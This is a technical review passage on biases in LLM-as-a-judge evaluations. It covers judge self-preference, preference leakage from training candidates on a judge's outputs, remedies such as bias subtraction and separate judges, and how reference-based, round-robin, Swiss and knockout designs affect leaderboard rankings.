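The easiest remedy is to ask the judge to reason before giving its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference on mathematics and factual questions, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. Working through the problem again can help a judge catch its own mistake. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, however, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen judges often favoured themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning seems to improve judges' accuracy without reliably reducing their self-preference.

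Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from a judge's scores. This requires human ratings on similar data, because the bias varied with the task. Most judges favoured themselves more on open questions than on summaries. Error in the estimate also matters in close contests. If a candidate from the judge's family wins 52% of its comparisons, subtracting the 5-point bonus estimated from the crossed panel leaves 47%, with a range of 46% to 48% from the panel's sampling error alone.

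A judge avoids the problem if its model family has no links to any candidate. Such a judge is hard to find for a large leaderboard, because the developers of the best judges also have candidates on it. An unrelated model can also check the first judge's verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) planted misleading cues, such as false appeals to authority, to test how well a second model corrects a judge. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, GPT-4o corrected more than a second Qwen model did for three of the four kinds of cue, but no reviewer was best for all four. The experiment tested whether outside review helps in general, but did not measure whether it removes favouritism.

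*Re-Search* uses three judges and excludes the one related to the candidate being scored. This creates a new problem if the judges differ in leniency. Suppose one judge scores everyone 0.6 points higher than the other two do, and its own family another 0.3 higher. With all three judges, that family gains an unfair 0.1 on average. If the lenient judge is excluded for that family only, the family loses 0.2 relative to everyone else, which is twice the original bias. The scores therefore need to be adjusted for leniency first. The main comparison in *Re-Search* avoids this problem because it measures how much each model gains between two conditions under the same judges.

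### When a panel keeps the bias

A panel of judges from several families reduces the effect of each judge's favouritism. If three judges each add 6 points to their own family's win rate, a candidate related to one of them gains 2 points from the average. With GPT, Claude and Gemini judges, candidates from those three families all gain the same 2 points, so comparisons between them are unaffected. A DeepSeek candidate gets no bonus and ends up 2 points too low relative to the others. A balanced panel therefore compares fairly only the families that have a judge on it, and only if the judges are equally partial.

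The choice of judges on a panel can decide close results. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each model family as the standard. Removing one family changed the winner in 2% to 13% of pairwise comparisons. Using only Gemma changed it in 58%, but mostly because Gemma picked whichever answer came first about 88% of the time.

Averaging over judges reduces only the biases that differ between them. Judge k's bias towards an answer can be written as B + u_k, where B is common to all the judges and u_k is specific to judge k. The panel's average bias is then B plus the average of the u_k. Adding judges shrinks the average of the u_k if the individual biases point in different directions, but it doesn't change B. Chen, Wang and colleagues use the majority vote of three outside judges as a standard, which assumes that those judges' biases are small or scattered around zero.

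A preference for formatting is a clear example of a bias that judges from different families share. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and only GPT-4o was close to the human rate. A panel with one judge each from Google, Anthropic and Meta would therefore keep nearly all of this preference.

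Majority voting can strengthen a shared bias. If three judges each independently choose markdown 75% of the time, the majority chooses it with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84%. Real judges tend to make the same choices on the same prompts, so the increase would be smaller.

A shared bias makes judges agree more, so agreement within the panel doesn't reveal it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reached the same conclusion independently, because they saw the same benchmark data in training, or because related training taught them to decide alike. Evidence from outside the panel can distinguish these causes. Soumik did this by changing only the formatting and asking people to make the same choice.

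## Candidates trained on the judge's own data

A candidate can be related to the judge even if the two come from different companies. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers, which teaches it to write like the stronger model. Or they optimise it on pairs of answers that the stronger model has labelled better and worse, which teaches it what the stronger model prefers. If the stronger model or a related one later acts as judge, it may favour the candidate for either reason. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name. It is harder to spot than favouritism that doesn't come from shared training data, because the candidate's name doesn't reveal it and most developers don't disclose their training data.

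### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

Much research on preference optimisation uses the UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into training pairs. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model, Zephyr 7B, beat text-davinci-003 on 90.6% of AlpacaEval's prompts. OpenAI models had written the dialogues,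 labelled the pairs, supplied the reference answers and judged the result. Tunstall and colleagues cautioned that GPT-4 favours models distilled from it.

A model optimised on UltraFeedback learns from labels produced by one release of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another release writes the reference answers and judges the model's outputs against them. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes fine-tuning on UltraFeedback as distillation from more capable models rather than learning directly from human feedback. Researchers kept using the dataset's GPT-4 scores, for instance in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025).

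### The leakage score

Li, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both data generators and judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The students were copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, each fine-tuned on one generator's answers. Both base models were pretrained versions, because instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's outputs. Pairs of students with the same base then answered the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard prompts, and the judges compared their answers directly, without a fixed reference.

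Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score for models i and j is

½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ].

These are the verdicts on two Mistral students on AlpacaEval's prompts:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

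GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and Gemini's averages 54.05%. When its own teacher is the judge, each student does 9.15 points better than its average, so the score is ½ × (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05), or 18.4%.

If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to D / (4A(1 − A)), where D is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and A is the average of those two rates. In a close contest, 4A(1 − A) is nearly 1, so the score is roughly D. Here D is 55.1 − 36.8, or 18.3 points. This gap combines both judges' favouritism, so if they are equally biased, each adds about nine points to its own student's win rate.

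The next table averages the scores over the two benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet joined in a later round.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
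| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is common in this experiment but not universal. The three highest scores all involve Gemini, and Llama shows leakage only when paired with Gemini. The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased, so Li, Sun and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Compared with the annotators' judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

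### Relation, training method and amount of data

Because of cost, most follow-up tests covered only the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest score for that base model. The averages by relation are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
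| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a fresh copy of Mistral 7B. The effect was almost as strong after this second round of copying. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This test most closely matches the case where a model learns from GPT-4's labels and is then judged by GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0.

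The different-series test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, which are also weaker. A judge that picks at random gives both students 50%, which produces a score of zero whichever series it belongs to. Some of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may come from noisier verdicts.

Leakage varied widely with the training method, from the 23.6% for fine-tuning on the judge's answers to only 5.2% for DPO on the judge's labels. In the DPO test, the student first learned from human-written data, and then GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better of two sampled answers to each prompt. Leakage was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. If two judges disagree on 30% of the prompts, the standard errors are about 2.4 and 1.9 points respectively, so only the Arena-Hard result is clearly above zero. Showing an untrained student four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt produced no leakage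 (−2.7%).

UltraFeedback probably causes more leakage than this DPO test suggests. GPT-4 wrote one of the four answers to roughly a quarter of the prompts, and DPO teaches the candidate to imitate those answers when they were preferred. Zephyr was also trained on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo before DPO.

Diluting the data weakened the effect. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the generator's answers with human-written data or answers from many models, keeping between 10% and 70% of the originals. The score rose with the share of the generator's answers, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

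The judges favoured their own students' answers but did not seem to recognise them. Asked which of two answers came from its own student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Li, Sun and colleagues interpret these results as roughly chance, but 29.8% is too low for guessing between two options. Llama may have detected a real difference but attributed it to the wrong student, or it may have failed to give usable replies. The students' answers did differ, since a small classifier identified which of the three wrote each answer with 82.4% accuracy.

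### Learned style or better answers?

The score compares two judges on the same two students, so a general difference in the students' quality mostly cancels out. The score then mainly reflects disagreement between the judges, which can arise without unfair judging. Suppose GPT-4o favors cautious answers and Gemini favors detailed ones. Each will write the kind of answer it favors, and its student will learn to do the same. Each judge will then prefer its own student, even though it applies the same criteria to both.

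The paper's definition of leakage is stricter than its score. The definition limits leakage to irrelevant features such as style, format and wording, and compares the related judge with an unrelated judge of equal ability. The score uses only judges that taught one of the two students being compared, so it leaves out Llama 3.3's verdicts on the contest between the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

To test whether irrelevant features affect the judge, Li, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers while keeping their content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and formatting seem to explain up to half of the effect in the first pair and about a quarter in the second,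 unless the rewriting also evened out the quality of the answers. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, which also suggests that taste contributes to it.

Human labels offer a more direct test. The researchers collected pairs in which one answer came from a "student", a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca that had learned from GPT-4's family. They measured how often GPT-4 picked the student's answer when people had rejected it, and subtracted how often it made the opposite error. The difference was 17.8 points in the students' favour. However, the paper's appendix describes the pairs as GPT-4's own answers against a student's. If so, the figure may largely measure ordinary self-preference, which makes it weaker evidence that GPT-4 unduly favours its students.

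### Students in the laboratory and in practice

Most developers train on data from several sources and then add preference optimisation, rather than only fine-tuning a base model on one generator's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues therefore also looked for leakage on real leaderboards, by comparing the ranks of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Chatbot Arena. The three Vicuna models, which learned from conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. That is four places in total, which could easily be chance. The average also leaves out WizardLM 13B, another model on the list that learned from OpenAI models' outputs.

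Cui and colleagues had already used other judges to test a model that learned from GPT-4's labels. They trained a reward model mainly on UltraFeedback, used it to optimise UltraLM 13B, and compared the result with text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three sets of prompts. On 266 comparisons, its average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 64.3% with human annotators and 76.1% with Claude 3 Sonnet, with ties not counted as wins. Leakage alone can't easily explain why the win rate was highest with Claude 3 Sonnet, which had no part in the labelling. But both opponents were OpenAI models, so a GPT-4 bias toward them could have hidden a bias toward the model that learned from its labels.

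The averages also hide large differences between prompt sets. GPT-4 gave the model an outright win rate 11 points lower than people did on one set and almost 15 points higher on another. With fewer than 100 comparisons per set, the standard errors are about five points, so this test can't rule out a bonus as small as the one Li, Sun and colleagues found for DPO.

### Evidence from 2026

A small study with much newer models found no leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data, in sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples. If Claude's preferences had leaked, the judge Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have become more generous relative to the judge GPT-6.1 Sol as the amount of Claude's data grew. No judge met the study's criterion for bias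 towards the source of the training data.

This is weak evidence against leakage in pairwise leaderboards. Even the smallest training set contained enough of Claude's answers to teach a style, and no student was trained on another generator's answers. The judges also scored each answer separately and often gave the highest mark, which left little room for favouritism to raise a score. Claude gave Granite an average correctness score of 0.88, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.73. Google's Gemma 4, which had no link to the data or the students, gave it 0.93. Without Gemma's score, Claude's leniency would have looked like favouritism.

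*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) supports one step of the proposed mechanism, that labels can pass on more than the task requires. Teachers with different value preferences labelled ordinary task data for three small models, and the models took on their teachers' values in every combination tested. The experiment didn't test whether a judge related to the teacher rewards those values.

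### What this does to comparisons of alignment methods

A GPT-4 judge may raise the scores of two methods trained on the same GPT-4 labels by about the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged, but it gives no such boost to a method that uses human labels.

The leakage scores suggest how large the bonus could be. If both judges are equally biased and the contest is close, DPO's leakage score of 5.2% means that a judge gives its student a win rate of 52.6% instead of 50%. That is a bonus of 0.10 in log-odds, or 18 Elo points. For fine-tuning on the judge's answers, the same calculation gives 0.48, or 84 Elo points. The example below uses the smaller value.

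| Method | Strength relative to reference | Bonus | Fair score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-4 labels | −0.30 | 0.10 | 42.6% | 45.0% |
| B, GPT-4 labels | −0.25 | 0.10 | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| C, human labels | −0.22 | 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% |

A and B stay in the right order, about a point apart, while C falls from first place to last. Awuni and colleagues report a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, so a bonus of two or three points is large enough to affect rankings on a real leaderboard.

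Zephyr's results show how such a comparison can mislead. With GPT-4 as judge, it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2 70B Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. The scores alone can't separate the effects of the labels, the base model and GPT-4's preferences as a judge, so they aren't enough to show that cheap AI labels work better than costly human ones.

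In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) held more of this constant by applying DPO to the same 13B model with 14 preference datasets. Their instruction-following score averages both versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On the AlpacaFarm data, the model scored 46.3 when trained on GPT-4's labels and 44.5 when trained on human labels. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the amount of data, because there were twice as many GPT-4 labels.

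UltraFeedback produced the best model overall, and its advantage wasn't limited to benchmarks judged by GPT-4. It beat HH-RLHF, a much larger set of human preferences, by 7.4 points on instruction-following, 4.9 on reasoning and 2.3 on coding, and the reasoning and coding benchmarks have right answers. GPT-4's labels are clearly useful training data. In another test, Ivison and colleagues trained one 70B reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture that included human preferences. The candidate optimised with the mixture had a win rate of 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 26.7% for the other, so mixing other data with GPT-4's labels doesn't always lower the score from a GPT-4 judge.

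Two methods may not get the same bonus even from identical labels. Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO, an older method that trains a reward model on the labels and then trains the candidate to write answers that model scores highly. Across five datasets, PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but by only 0.1 on overall instruction-following, which also includes AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval. PPO tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1 too, so if the three benchmarks count equally, it must have trailed DPO by about three points on IFEval. PPO would produce this pattern if it adapted more closely to the labeller's preferences, but longer answers could also produce it.

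### Remedies

In Li, Sun and colleagues' test on human-labelled pairs, telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce the error gap, which went from 17.8 to 18.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The best method estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and subtracted it, which reduced the gap to 7.3.

A safer approach is to use unrelated models as labeller and judge. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, trained models to rank children's stories by cultural relevance. Llama 3.1 8B provided the labels, and Yi 1.5 9B did all the final scoring and had no part in training, tuning or model selection. When Yi scored the rankings, sorting the stories by Llama's scores beat a random order (0.689 against 0.571 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1), so part of the signal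 carried over to an unrelated judge. Because Llama didn't judge the final results, the experiment doesn't show how much it would have inflated them. Applied to models trained on UltraFeedback, the same rule would exclude every GPT model as judge.

An open-weight judge from another developer may not be independent either, because many such judges were trained on GPT-4's verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's judgments and another on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They tested both on pairs built so that GPT-4's answer was the worse one. The copy trained on GPT-4's judgments chose correctly 18.2% of the time and the other 26.9%, although the first was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons. Training only on examples where the two GPT models chose the same answer narrowed the gap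 to five points. The gap that remained suggests that the GPT models' written explanations also pass on their preferences. To reduce the bias, the researchers use a second model to filter out doubtful labels and revise the explanations.

Human votes on a sample of the answers can correct for leakage if they cover each candidate separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used human labels for 10% of the comparisons to correct GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on six Chatbot Arena models, which brought the ranking closer to the human one. Suppose a judge recognises a candidate's real wins with probability a and its real losses with probability b. A true win rate θ then appears as p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), so

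θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

If the judge favours a candidate that learned from its labels, a might be 0.85 and b only 0.70, so a measured win rate of 55% would correspond to a true win rate of 45%. For an unrelated candidate with a and b both at 0.78, a measured 50% is a true 50%. Correcting both win rates with the same a and b would leave the candidates in the wrong order.

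## Reference-based, round-robin and Swiss designs compared

A single reference can distort a ranking because each candidate's score depends on how it does against that one opponent. Round-robin and Swiss designs reduce the influence of any one opponent by comparing the candidates with each other. A round-robin design compares every pair of models, while a Swiss design compares each model with a few others of roughly equal strength. Neither design corrects the judge's biases, which can affect the verdict whichever models are compared.

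### When Bradley-Terry leaves the order alone

Researchers often recommend round-robin tournaments and the Bradley-Terry model together, which makes it easy to credit the model with improvements that come from the extra comparisons. In a reference-based design, the Bradley-Terry fit can't change the candidates' order at all. Suppose candidate i wins w_i of its n_i comparisons with the reference, counting ties as half, and set the reference's strength to zero. The fit chooses the strengths that maximise

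Σ_i [ w_i ln p_i + (n_i − w_i) ln(1 − p_i) ], where p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i)).

Each strength appears in only one term of the sum, so the fit handles each candidate separately. The derivative with respect to s_i is w_i − n_i p_i, which is zero when p_i = w_i / n_i. The fitted strength is therefore

s_i = ln( w_i / (n_i − w_i) ),

the log-odds of the win rate. It rises whenever the win rate rises, so both scores put the candidates in the same order. Arena-Hard's style control is an exception, because its shared style coefficients link the candidates' scores.

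Ranking by win rate and ranking with a Bradley-Terry fit can also place the reference itself differently. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues rank by win rate, they score the reference at 100% minus the candidates' average win rate against it. If the candidates beat a weak reference 80% of the time on average, the reference scores 20%. A candidate that beats the reference only 30% of the time then ranks above it, although the judge usually prefers the reference's answers to that candidate's. A Bradley-Terry fit correctly ranks the reference above that candidate.

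In a complete round robin where every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in the same order as their total wins. The maximum-likelihood fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If A's fitted strength is higher than B's, A is predicted to do better than B against every third opponent and to win more than half of its comparisons with B, so A must also have more total wins. The fit can change the order only when models have faced different opponents, or the same opponents a different number of times.

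### What the designs cost

The table uses the 22 models and 750 prompts from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. Judging every pair in both orders would double the number of verdicts.

| Design | Comparisons per prompt | Verdicts on 750 prompts | Verdicts to add a 23rd model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 21 | 15,750 | 750 |
| Knockout on each prompt | 21 | 15,750 | New brackets needed |
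| SWIM (Swiss) | 75 | 56,250 | 3,750 |
| Round robin | 231 | 173,250 | 16,500 |

A round robin requires 11 times as many comparisons as a single reference here, and the ratio grows with the number of models. For 200 models, a reference-based design takes 199 comparisons per prompt, SWIM takes 1,338 and a round robin takes 19,900. The cost of generating answers is the same in every design because each model answers each prompt once.

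If all the models were equally strong and the verdicts independent, the standard error of the difference between two candidates would be about 18 Elo points with one reference and 4 with the round robin. The real improvement is smaller because all the comparisons use the same 750 prompts. If those prompts suit one candidate, adding opponents won't remove that advantage.

### SWIM: finding opponents of similar strength

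Xu and colleagues proposed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, to get most of the benefit of a round robin with fewer comparisons. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Put one randomly chosen model on the list.
2. Choose another model at random and compare it, on every prompt, with a random model from the list.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts so far, which gives a first estimate of the newcomer's strength.
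4. Compare the newcomer with the closest model in strength that it hasn't met, then refit. Repeat until it has met log₂ s opponents, rounded up, where s is the number of models on the list. The minimum is one opponent.
5. Add the newcomer to the list and return to step 2 until every model has a place.

Suppose a newcomer wins 64% of its comparisons with an opponent rated 1,100. That implies a lead of 100 Elo points, so its next opponent is the model rated closest to 1,200. On a list of 22 models, it meets five opponents in total.

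Comparing models of similar strength measures the gap between them more precisely. With 750 independent verdicts, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 13 Elo points if the verdicts split evenly and 29 if they split 95% to 5%.

Other methods use the same principle. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) finds a model's approximate place by binary search, then re-ranks it among its neighbours. A version that compared every pair needed about four times as many judgments. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* chooses which pairs to compare using the estimated uncertainty in the models' strengths.

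These savings make the rankings somewhat less stable. SWIM randomizes the order of entry and each newcomer's first opponent, so two runs on the same answers can produce different rankings, even if the judge always gives the same verdicts.

### Arena-lite: a knockout on every prompt

Arena-lite, which Son, Oh and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs a separate knockout tournament on each prompt. Each tournament places the models in a new random bracket, and the judge compares the two answers in each match to decide which model advances. After all the tournaments, a Bradley-Terry fit converts the match results into ratings.

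Each match in a knockout eliminates one model, so 22 models need 21 matches per prompt, whatever the bracket. A reference-based design needs the same number, but each knockout match compares two candidates of interest. A model in the knockout plays 1.9 matches per prompt on average, compared with one for a candidate in the reference-based design.

A model that usually loses in the first round plays far fewer matches than one that often reaches the final, so the ratings of low-ranked models are less precise. An average pair meets on only about 68 of the 750 prompts (750 / 11), though two strong models meet more often because they stay in the tournament longer.

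Knockouts may also understate the differences between specialised models. A model that is good at programming advances on programming prompts and then faces others that did well on the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a model's strength is the same on every prompt, so it gives too little credit for beating these opponents.

### An invented example with four models

The following win rates are invented. A and B are two candidates of similar strength, R is a strong model and S is a weak one. Each row gives a model's win rate against each of the others, and the last column gives the sum.

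| Model | Against A | Against B | Against R | Against S | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 40% | 60% | 1.52 |
| B | 48% | – | 45% | 55% | 1.48 |
| R | 60% | 55% | – | 70% | 1.85 |
| S | 40% | 45% | 30% | – | 1.15 |

B ranks above A by 45% to 40% when R is the reference, but A ranks above B by 60% to 55% when the reference is S. A also leads in the round robin, by 1.52 wins to 1.48.

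The round robin's result depends on which other models take part. Suppose a developer submits a slightly updated version of R that has the same win rates as R against A and B. A's total rises by 0.40 to 1.92 and B's by 0.45 to 1.93, so B moves ahead, even though neither candidate has changed and A still wins 52% of their direct comparisons. Adding a near copy of S instead would have widened A's lead.

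Now suppose the judge favours B and adds 6 points to its win rate against every opponent.

| Design | A, fair judge | B, fair judge | A, biased judge | B, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 40% | 45% | 40% | 51% |
| Reference S | 60% | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| Round robin | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.66 |

B now ranks above A in all three designs and wins 54% of their direct comparisons. The designs agree because they share an error, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct. The round robin even inflates B's lead relative to the fair result, because B receives the bonus against three opponents and A loses 6 points in their direct comparison.

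Even with the fair judge, SWIM can rank either A or B first, depending on which opponent it randomly picks for B's first match. Suppose R, S, A and B enter in that order and A's only opponent on entry is R. If B first meets R, B's estimated strength is closest to A's, so B meets A second. A then has 0.92 wins against B and R, and B has 0.93 against A and R, so B ranks higher. If B first meets S, it again meets A second, but the fit puts A ahead.

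### How well round robins match human rankings

Xu and colleagues compared their round-robin ranking of 20 models and AlpacaEval's published scores with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2024. They also applied AlpacaEval's length correction to the round robin. The table converts their Kendall's tau values into the number of model pairs, out of 190, that each ranking orders differently from the human one.

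| Scores | AlpacaEval: tau | Pairs out of order | Round robin: tau | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.632 | 35 | 0.684 | 30 |
| Length-controlled | 0.821 | 17 | 0.863 | 13 |

With length control, the round robin corrects four pairs. Length control corrects 18 pairs on AlpacaEval and 17 in the round robin, raising tau by 0.18 to 0.19. This comparison somewhat favors length control because the human ranking was also adjusted for style. Still, correcting one known bias of the judge improved agreement with the human ranking far more than adding about 170 pairings did.

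Adding opponents doesn't correct a judge's bias toward long answers, because the bias applies against any opponent. Yi-34B-Chat was 17th in the human ranking but seventh on AlpacaEval by raw win rate, and the round robin moved it only to eighth. Controlling for length moved it to 14th in both.

The four pairs that the round robin corrects with length control are these:

| Order in the human ranking | Lead in human rating | Lead in round-robin rating | AlpacaEval scores |
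|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview over Yi-Large Preview | 30 | 1 | 50.0% and 51.9% |
| GPT-4-0314 over Qwen1.5-72B | 52 | 9 | 35.3% and 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Qwen1.5-72B | 49 | 2 | 34.9% and 36.6% |
| Claude 2 over Mistral Medium | 3 | 1 | 28.2% and 28.6% |

All four changes are in the right direction, but three depend on leads of one or two Elo points. A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%, so a slightly different set of prompts could have reversed any of those three. Claude 2 and Mistral Medium are also nearly tied in the human ranking.

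AlpacaEval also uses one verdict per prompt, while Xu and colleagues averaged four, covering both orders of the outputs. Some of the gain may therefore come from less noise and position bias rather than from the change of opponents. A fairer test would rank the models by their win rates against GPT-4 Preview in the new data, which also average four verdicts, and compare that ranking with the round robin.

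The method of counting verdicts also matters a little. Without length control, Xu and colleagues' main round robin, which counted the judge's probabilities as fractional wins, left 30 pairs out of order. Rounding each preference to a win or a loss left 32, and rounding but counting near-even preferences as ties left 31.

In random subsets of the 20 models, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin did, and both agreed with it better than AlpacaEval's raw scores at every pool size. With all 20 models, SWIM needs 65 of the 190 pairings, so most of the round robin's extra comparisons seem to add little.

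The larger experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives less support for the round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the round-robin ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, while rankings from single references averaged 0.480, a difference of fewer than two pairs out of 210. Six of the 22 references did better than the round robin, although nobody could have known in advance which six. With the weakest judge, Qwen3 8B, single references averaged slightly higher than the round robin, at 0.343 to 0.333.

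The average reference needs about 600 prompts to come this close. The round robin's average agreement with humans barely changed between 50 and 750 prompts, though it varied less from sample to sample with more prompts.

A round robin may therefore be worth considering when prompts are scarce or answers are expensive to generate. With 22 models, a round robin on 68 prompts needs about as many verdicts as a single reference on 750. Its average agreement might be similar, but any one run would be less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that making more comparisons on fewer prompts reduced agreement with Chatbot Arena, which is a reason for caution.

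### JudgeArena: placing a new model among human votes

A developer can also compare a new model with opponents whose strengths people have already measured. Lushtaku and colleagues added this option to their JudgeArena toolkit, described in August 2026. The new model answers prompts from past Chatbot Arena battles, and a judge compares its answers with those of models that took part. A single Bradley-Terry fit then combines these verdicts with the human votes on the older models.

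The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the toolkit converts the difference into a probability:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A))).

Scores of 8 and 5 give the higher-scoring answer a 71% chance of winning, and even scores of 10 and 0 give it only a 95% chance. Lushtaku and colleagues found that using these probabilities produced more accurate ratings than treating every verdict as a full win or loss.

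To test the judge, they had it replace the human voters on 2,000 battles, 100 for each of 20 models. Its ratings differed from the human ones by 54 Elo points on average. An error of that size can make one of two equal models appear to win 58% of the time. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since a rating based on 100 independent battles has a standard error of about 35 points. The method can place a new model in the right part of the leaderboard, but it can't reliably rank models of similar strength.

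Lushtaku and colleagues then rated eight open models, using 1,000 judged battles for each. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 886 (95% interval 845 to 912) and Olmo-3-7B scored 854 (807 to 881). The 32-point gap is smaller than the judge's average error. Both models come from the same developer, so some of that error may affect them equally, but the intervals don't show how much.

The quality of the judge is uncertain too. In a separate test on 20 models, Gemma 4 31B's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91), and DeepSeek-V3.2's had a correlation of 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92). These results are too imprecise to show which judge ranks models better. Estimates of agreement on individual verdicts had narrower intervals, but agreement was low. Gemma's Cohen's kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers labelled 200 battles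 themselves, they reached only 0.2, so differences in taste probably explain much of the disagreement.

A further problem is that people determine the older models' ratings, while the judge determines the newcomer's. If the judge overrates every newcomer by 30 points, newcomers remain comparable with each other but rank too high among the older models. Using many opponents doesn't remove this error, because the judge decides all of the newcomer's battles.

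### Ratings that resist copies

In the invented example, a near copy of R was enough to change the round-robin order. This can easily happen in practice, because developers submit several versions of the same model. Four of Xu and colleagues' 20 models were versions of GPT-4.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating method clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of a model leaves existing ratings unchanged. Average win rates and Elo ratings don't have this property. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the wins have different values. Ranking by average payoff put rock first when the strategies were evenly distributed and scissors first when most were close to paper. Changing the mix of opponents could put any of the three first.

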